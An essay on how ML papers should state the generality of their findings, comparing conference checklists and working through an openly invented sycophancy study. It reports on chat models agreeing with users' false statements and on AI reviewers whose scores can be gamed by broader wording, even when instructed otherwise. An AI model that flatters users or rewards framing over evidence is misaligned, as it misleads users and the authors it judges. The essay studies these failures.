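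Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested how AI reviewers react to wording. They took 120 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each rewrite every paper from abstract to conclusion. In one version, the models were told to make the claims sound more broadly applicable without going beyond the evidence. In another, they tied the claims more closely to the datasets, tasks and kinds of model studied. The models were told to leave the methods, experimental settings and reported values unchanged.

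Five AI reviewers then rated the original and rewritten versions without knowing how the wording had changed. The possible ratings were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, with 6 meaning just above the acceptance threshold. On average, broader wording raised the rating by 0.14 points and narrower wording lowered it by 0.29. A drop of two points in about one review in seven, such as from 8 to 6, would lower the average by 0.29 if the other ratings stayed the same. The share of ratings at 6 or above was 9 percentage points higher for the broader versions than for the narrower ones.

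The reviewers differed considerably. The table shows the average change in rating under the standard review instructions, combining the papers rewritten by both models.

| AI reviewer | Broader wording | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.43 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.19 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.14 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.37 |

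All five models preferred the broader version to the narrower one. GPT-5.5 hardly penalised narrow wording, while Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its ratings for both versions, as it did for most kinds of rewriting. An author who doesn't know which model will review a paper therefore can't tell how much a narrow claim will lower its rating.

Two other kinds of rewording affected ratings more. When the rewriting models emphasised the favourable comparisons in a paper's results, ratings rose by 0.29, and when they de-emphasised them, ratings fell by 0.30. More assertive claims of novelty raised ratings by 0.19, and more cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. Simpler or more elaborate vocabulary made almost no difference.

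Reviewers penalised narrower wording about twice as much as they rewarded broader wording. One possible reason is that authors already word their claims broadly, which would leave little room to broaden them further.

The review form may also have contributed. It listed "narrow scope" among the typical reasons for a 5, just below the threshold, along with claims stronger than the evidence. But the rewriting did not narrow the studies themselves, so a reviewer who judged only the study should have given the same rating. Li and colleagues also tried stricter instructions that told the AI reviewers not to reward confident framing without evidence. The average rating fell by 1.36 points, but the gap between broad and narrow versions stayed at about 0.4.

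The experiment is less conclusive about whether reviewers would penalise a constraints-on-generality statement. The narrower versions limited claims to what the authors had tested, whereas in such a statement authors also predict where else the result should hold and explain why. Reviewers might well give credit for that reasoning. The rewriting may also have changed more than scope. Software checked that citations, equations and code were intact, but not that every sentence kept its meaning, and narrower claims may also sound less confident.

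The results also don't show what people would do, as Li and colleagues point out. On the original papers, the rank correlation between the AI ratings and the average human rating ranged from 0.40 to 0.62 (1 would mean the same ranking), depending on the model and the instructions. Under the standard instructions, all five models also gave higher ratings than people did, by between 0.4 and 2.9 points on average.

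AI and human reviewers also criticise different things. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Nearly all the models devoted less of their criticism to clarity than people did, and several devoted more to reproducibility. The paper cites an earlier study by Ye and colleagues, which found language models 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that authors had already disclosed. An AI reviewer may therefore list an author's stated limitations as weaknesses. That would confirm the fear about giving reviewers "fuel", although a reviewer who repeats a limitation doesn't necessarily lower the score for it.

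### Evidence from human reviewers

In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues studied reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They used GPT-4o to sort the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers listed for 4,000 papers, then tested which features best predicted each rating. Criticism of a paper's novelty or contribution was the best predictor, followed by criticism of its experiments. One of the most common complaints about experiments was that they used too few datasets or covered a limited domain.

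ICLR reviewers object to narrow testing, and papers with criticised experiments tend to get lower ratings. Narrow testing may lower the rating, but this correlation has other possible explanations. Teams that test on few datasets may also do weaker work in other respects, or a reviewer who already dislikes a paper may look for more to criticise. On average, reviewers wrote 206 words about the weaknesses of rejected papers and 168 about those of papers chosen for talks.

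Even if narrow testing lowers ratings, reviewers may be judging the study rather than the authors' candour about its scope. Kargaran and colleagues analysed reviews and authors' replies, not how the papers described their scope. A team that tested two datasets but wrote as if it had tested twenty could have received the same complaint.

The link that Magnusson and colleagues found between fuller reporting and acceptance may exist only because authors who report more also run better studies. To measure the effect of candour, researchers would have to randomly assign human reviewers to broad and narrow versions of the same paper, as Li and colleagues did with models. The interviews by Smith and colleagues can't replace such an experiment, because they record only how authors expect reviewers to behave.

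Authors at ICLR can at least reply to a complaint. In 2025, reviewers raised 23% of their ratings after the authors replied, and lowered about 1%. Ratings tended to rise when a reply backed a clarification with evidence, and to stay the same when it offered a vague defence. This too is only a correlation, and ratings near the threshold are the most likely to change whatever the authors write. If a reviewer objects that a study covers only one model, an author who named that model in the abstract, instead of writing "language models", can point out that the claim goes no further.

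### What requiring a statement would change

If only one paper in a reviewer's batch states where its findings are not expected to hold, it may look weaker than the others. A conference can remove the disadvantage of including such a statement by requiring one in every paper, as natural language processing conferences did with the Limitations section.

Requiring a constraints-on-generality statement would not remove the reward for broad wording elsewhere in the paper. If every paper responded to rewording as the average paper did in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and all authors narrowed their claims, every rating would fall by 0.29 points. A conference that accepts a fixed share of papers would then accept the same ones as before. But any author who switched back to broad wording would gain about 0.43 points on everyone else. That author could still comply with the requirement by writing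 a careful statement in the discussion section while leaving "language models" in the title.

A conference that requires the statement should therefore also require that the title and abstract claim no more than it does. Reviewers could check this quickly, because the authors would already have named their target population. The conference should also reconsider its review form. It could ask reviewers whether the finding would matter if it held only for the named population, instead of listing "narrow scope" as a reason for a low rating. Reviewers could still reject a trivial result, but authors would gain less by describing it broadly. If the conference uses AI reviewers, it should test them on matched versions of the same paper, since telling them to ignore framing did not make them do so.

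Authors could still name a very large target population in the statement. A failed replication would count against them, but probably long after the conference had accepted the paper. Reviewers would have to ask what evidence or theory supports a population that large.

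## One study written up under each form

In the invented sycophancy study, a team told four chat models to correct users' false statements. The share of sycophantic answers fell by 24, 18, 6 and 4 percentage points.

Filling in the forms requires some further details, which are also invented. The first two models are the small and large versions of one open-weight family, and the other two are the small and large versions of another developer's family. All the questions were factual questions in English about history, geography or science. The team ran its tests in March 2026 with reasoning off. It tried two wordings of the instruction, and neither the wording nor the subject of the questions made much difference. Without the instruction, the models in the first family agreed with 40% and 31% of users' false statements, and those in the second with 11% and 8%.

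The draft is titled "Telling Chat Models to Correct Users Reduces Sycophancy", and the main sentence of its abstract is "A one-sentence instruction makes chat models less sycophantic."

### The least that each form accepts

For the first two items of the NeurIPS checklist, the team could write:

"Claims: Yes. We state our main result in the abstract and introduction and support it in Section 4."

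"Limitations: Yes. In Section 6, we note that we tested only four models."

A strict reviewer could object to the phrase "chat models" in the abstract, but others would accept both answers. Someone who wants to use the instruction with a fifth model can't tell whether to expect a cut of 24 points or 4, or whether "chat models" includes closed products. In its guidelines on limitations, NeurIPS adds that results often depend on implicit assumptions, which authors should articulate. The team hasn't stated its main assumption, that other chat models resemble these four. Readers should at least be able to find out which four models the team used, because NeurIPS reminds authors in its item on licences to state the version of any existing asset, including models.

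At an ACL conference, the team could submit this Limitations section:

"We tested only four open-weight models, in English and with reasoning off. Our findings may not generalize to other settings. In future work, we plan to test more models and languages."

Readers now know more about the tests but still can't tell what results the team expects under other conditions. The instruction might work less well in French, or a model that reasons before answering might not need it. ACL Rolling Review's checklist guidance lists too few datasets, languages or runs as examples of narrow testing, which reminds authors to mention that they tested in English but not to mention their choice of models.

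The checklist answer about limitations can be even shorter. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with their ACL paper, Ruan and Gurevych (2026) answered yes and added, "This paper has a Limitations section." That may be standard wording, since every paper must have one, and readers can't judge the section's quality from it. ACL Rolling Review warns authors that answering yes without a section number or justification can lead to rejection without review.

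For the broader-impact statement, ICML might accept its stock sentence. If the team writes its own, one sentence could be enough:

"Less sycophantic chat models could help people avoid false beliefs, although people might also trust these models too much."

The team tested the models without standing instructions, but a company that builds an assistant usually adds some. These might already tell the assistant to correct users, or to be agreeable. The sentence leaves out whether the benefit would survive in either case. ACL Rolling Review's checklist is more helpful here, because its guidance on risks suggests considering whether the research contributes to overgeneralization. The team could respond by warning developers not to assume a large benefit in models that already correct most users.

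The team has no model card to write, since it didn't release a model. (Authors who do release one should document it in a structured template under item 13 of the NeurIPS checklist, and ACL Rolling Review encourages them to add a model card to the supplementary material.) But the developer of the first family could add the result to the evaluation field of its smaller model's card:

"Agreement with users' false statements: 40%, or 16% with an instruction to correct them. English factual questions, reasoning off, March 2026."

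This is the most precise entry so far, and a customer who uses exactly this model in English with reasoning off can rely on it. It doesn't cover the larger model in the same family or the versions other people make by training the downloaded model further, and a customer may be using one of those versions.

REFORMS takes the most work. The checklist may not apply to a study of existing language models, but the team could complete its six scope items like this:

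| Item | Shortest plausible entry |
|---|---|
| 1a, population | "Open-weight chat models" |
| 1b, why study it | "Many companies build products on them" |
| 3b, source of the sample | "Models our server could run in March 2026; questions from a public trivia collection" |
| 3g, why the source is representative | "It includes popular families and both small and large models" |
| 8a, evidence of external validity | "Sycophancy fell in both families" |
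| 8b, where the finding should not hold | "Closed models; languages other than English" |

Readers now know which models the claim covers. They still can't tell that the effect varied sixfold within that population, or whether a third developer's models would behave more like the first family or the second. The answer to 8b gives no reason to expect the claim to fail for closed models, so the team may only mean that it didn't test any.

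The answer to 1a also affects the statistics, because, as Kapoor and colleagues note, measures of uncertainty are based on the population of interest. The team named open-weight chat models in general, so it should report the interval of −2 to 28 points for the average effect in that population, as well as the interval of 11 to 15 points for its four models. If the team doubts that the four are representative, it should say so under 8a.

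### A full statement of generality

A constraints-on-generality statement for the study could be about 150 words long:

"We expect the instruction to reduce sycophantic answers to English factual questions by at least 10 points in open-weight chat models with reasoning off. This applies to any such model that, without the instruction, agrees with at least 30% of users' false statements. We believe these models can usually produce the right answer but have not learned to contradict users. Only two models, both from one developer, support this, and we formed the explanation after seeing the results. Changing the instruction's wording or the subject of the questions made little difference, so we expect neither to matter. We expect reductions of only a few points in models that already correct most users, as in our second family, and no reduction in flattery about opinions, which the instruction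 does not cover. We have not tested reasoning mode, other sampling settings, other languages or later versions. A reduction of less than 10 points in another developer's model from the target population would count against our claim."

Before trying the instruction on a model, other researchers can check whether the model belongs to this population by asking it the questions without the instruction and counting how often it agrees with the false statements. The 30% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because the team had no models between 11% and 31%. The statement doesn't cover a model that agrees 20% of the time, and the team would do better to admit this than to lower the threshold without evidence.

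The prediction of a small effect in models like the second family's is partly arithmetic, because a model that agrees with 8% of false statements can't improve by more than 8 points. The prediction about models that agree often is riskier, and the evidence for it is weak. The interval for a single new model ran from −21 to 47, so the four results alone can't support a minimum of 10 points. To reach that minimum, the team also has to rely on its belief about why the instruction works.

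The team could test that belief without any new models by asking the same questions with the false statements removed. If the first family's models usually answer correctly, they have the information and the explanation remains plausible. If they still get the questions wrong, they lack the information, and the team would need another explanation for the improvement.

The statement names the population in advance, which makes it clearer which new studies count as direct replications. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* gives this as the purpose of such statements. The statement's last sentence also specifies which result would count against the claim. However, a replication has its own sampling error. With a standard error of 2 points, as in the original study, a measured cut of 9 points would be compatible with a true cut of 10 or more. A measured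 cut of 6 points would have a 95% interval of about 2 to 10, and anything lower would clearly contradict the claim. Researchers could publish such a result, since ACL Rolling Review explicitly welcomes papers on earlier results that do not generalize.

Each of the few untested conditions is listed for a reason. Michaelov and colleagues report that how a model chooses each next word substantially affects the text it produces. They also cite evidence that a model can change abruptly even when its developer only adds more training data from similar sources, so the team shouldn't assume its result will hold for the next release. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to keep a copy of an open-weight model if they can, in case the developer updates or withdraws it. A later team could then at least repeat the study on the original models.

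The team still needs a Limitations section for measurement faults. For example, if it used another language model to decide which answers were sycophantic, the section should discuss possible scoring errors, because Michaelov and colleagues describe the available methods of scoring text, including the use of a language model, as brittle and noisy.

At an ACL conference, the statement can go in the Limitations section, provided the agreement rates of 40%, 31%, 11% and 8% are already in the main text. At NeurIPS, the team can put the statement in the discussion. It shouldn't put those rates only in an appendix, because NeurIPS considers that an inappropriate place for critical experiments that support the main claims.

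### Rewriting the abstract to match

The abstract's main sentence was "A one-sentence instruction makes chat models less sycophantic." To match the statement, the team could replace it with:

"Instructing four open-weight chat models to correct users' false statements reduced their sycophantic answers to English factual questions. The reduction was 18 to 24 percentage points in the two models that often gave such answers and 4 to 6 points in the two that rarely did."

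The new sentence is longer but more useful, because developers who read it will know to measure how often their own model agrees with users before deciding whether to add the instruction. If the team has room, it can add, "We expect cuts of at least 10 points in other open-weight models that often agree with users, but have not tested any." The title needs to change too, perhaps to "Telling Two Families of Open Chat Models to Correct Users Reduces Sycophancy".

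Authors can make such changes late. ICML 2026 set its abstract deadline five days before its full-paper deadline and let authors edit the title and abstract in between, though it warned against submitting placeholders. It also required a short lay summary of every accepted paper. The team should check this summary too, because "AI chatbots become more honest when told to" would make a broader claim than the revised abstract. ICML publishes the originally submitted version of each accepted paper with the final one, so readers can see whether a claim became broader or narrower during review.

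### The forms compared

The table shows what each form requires of authors. A careful author can always add more.

| Form | Names the target population | Justifies the sample | Says where the finding should fail | Binds the abstract | Checked by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS item 1, claims | No | No | No | Yes | Reviewers can compare the answer with the paper |
| NeurIPS item 2, limitations | No | No | No, though it suggests describing conditions of poor performance | No | Reviewers, as above |
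| ACL Limitations section | No | No | No | No | Organisers check that it exists; reviewers can judge the content |
| Broader-impact statement | No | No | No | No | Ethics reviewers, if someone flags the paper |
| Model card | No, only the model it describes | No | Only as out-of-scope uses of that model | No | Nobody routinely |
| REFORMS scope items | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Referees, if they or the journal ask for the form |
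| Constraints-on-generality statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reviewers, and later anyone who attempts a replication |

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an earlier NeurIPS checklist had no question about the target population because research on methods often aims to improve performance on a benchmark. That reason fits a team trying to beat a score on a fixed set of images better than it fits the sycophancy team, which wants to know what chat models do.

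Only item 1 of the NeurIPS checklist sets requirements for the abstract, and authors can't avoid it by choosing a more ambitious category of paper. The Concept and Feasibility category is for novel ideas too large to validate in one paper, but NeurIPS tells reviewers that the claims in these papers must still have strong support. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* proposes putting the statement in the discussion section, so the team had to rewrite its abstract separately.

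The last column describes opportunities to check, which reviewers may not take. NeurIPS tells authors in its template that reviewers will be asked to use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in its reviewer guidance it only invites reviewers to "feel free to use" it. For REFORMS, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a referee with concerns about a study ask for a completed checklist with the revised paper. A referee could ask for a constraints-on-generality statement in the same way at any venue, even one that doesn't mention such statements.

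### Common faults and how to spot them

Some authors describe future work instead of stating a limit. The team's Limitations section, for example, includes the sentence "In future work, we plan to test more models and languages." A reviewer can check for this by crossing out every sentence about plans. If nothing remains, the authors have not stated a limit. Here the first sentence remains and gives the limits of the tests, so the plan does no harm.

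A limit can also lack a direction, as in "Our findings may not generalize to other settings." Deleting "not" tests for this. "Our findings may generalize to other settings" is just as true, and no experiment could show that either version was wrong. Deleting "not" from "We do not expect the instruction to reduce flattery about opinions" reverses the prediction, so that sentence does have a direction. Authors who have no idea what to expect can write "We don't know whether the instruction works in French", which is more honest than a vague warning.

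Sometimes a stated limitation contradicts the title. Suppose the team kept "Telling Chat Models to Correct Users Reduces Sycophancy" and wrote under Limitations, "We make no claims about models other than the four we tested." The title is a claim about chat models in general. Reviewers can find these contradictions by reading the limitations right after the title and abstract, before the details of the experiment make the broad wording seem natural. They should also check any advice in the conclusion, because a team that makes no claims about other models has no basis for recommending the instruction to all developers.

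Authors who have learned to avoid broad claims may define the population so narrowly that the claim covers only the cases they tested. The sycophancy team could limit its claim to "these four models, on these questions, in March 2026, with reasoning off". A reviewer can spot this problem by trying to name one untested case that the claim covers, and here there is none. Another team could rerun the tests to check the numbers, but results from a new model or new questions could never contradict the claim, and nobody choosing a model today would learn anything from it.

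The definition of a population can also be uninformative because it is circular, as in "chat models that respond to instructions of this kind". If the instruction fails in a new model, the authors can say that the model never belonged to the population. The reviewer should ask whether someone could tell, before running the experiment, if a model belongs. The 30% threshold in the team's statement passes this test because anyone can measure the rate of agreement without using the instruction.
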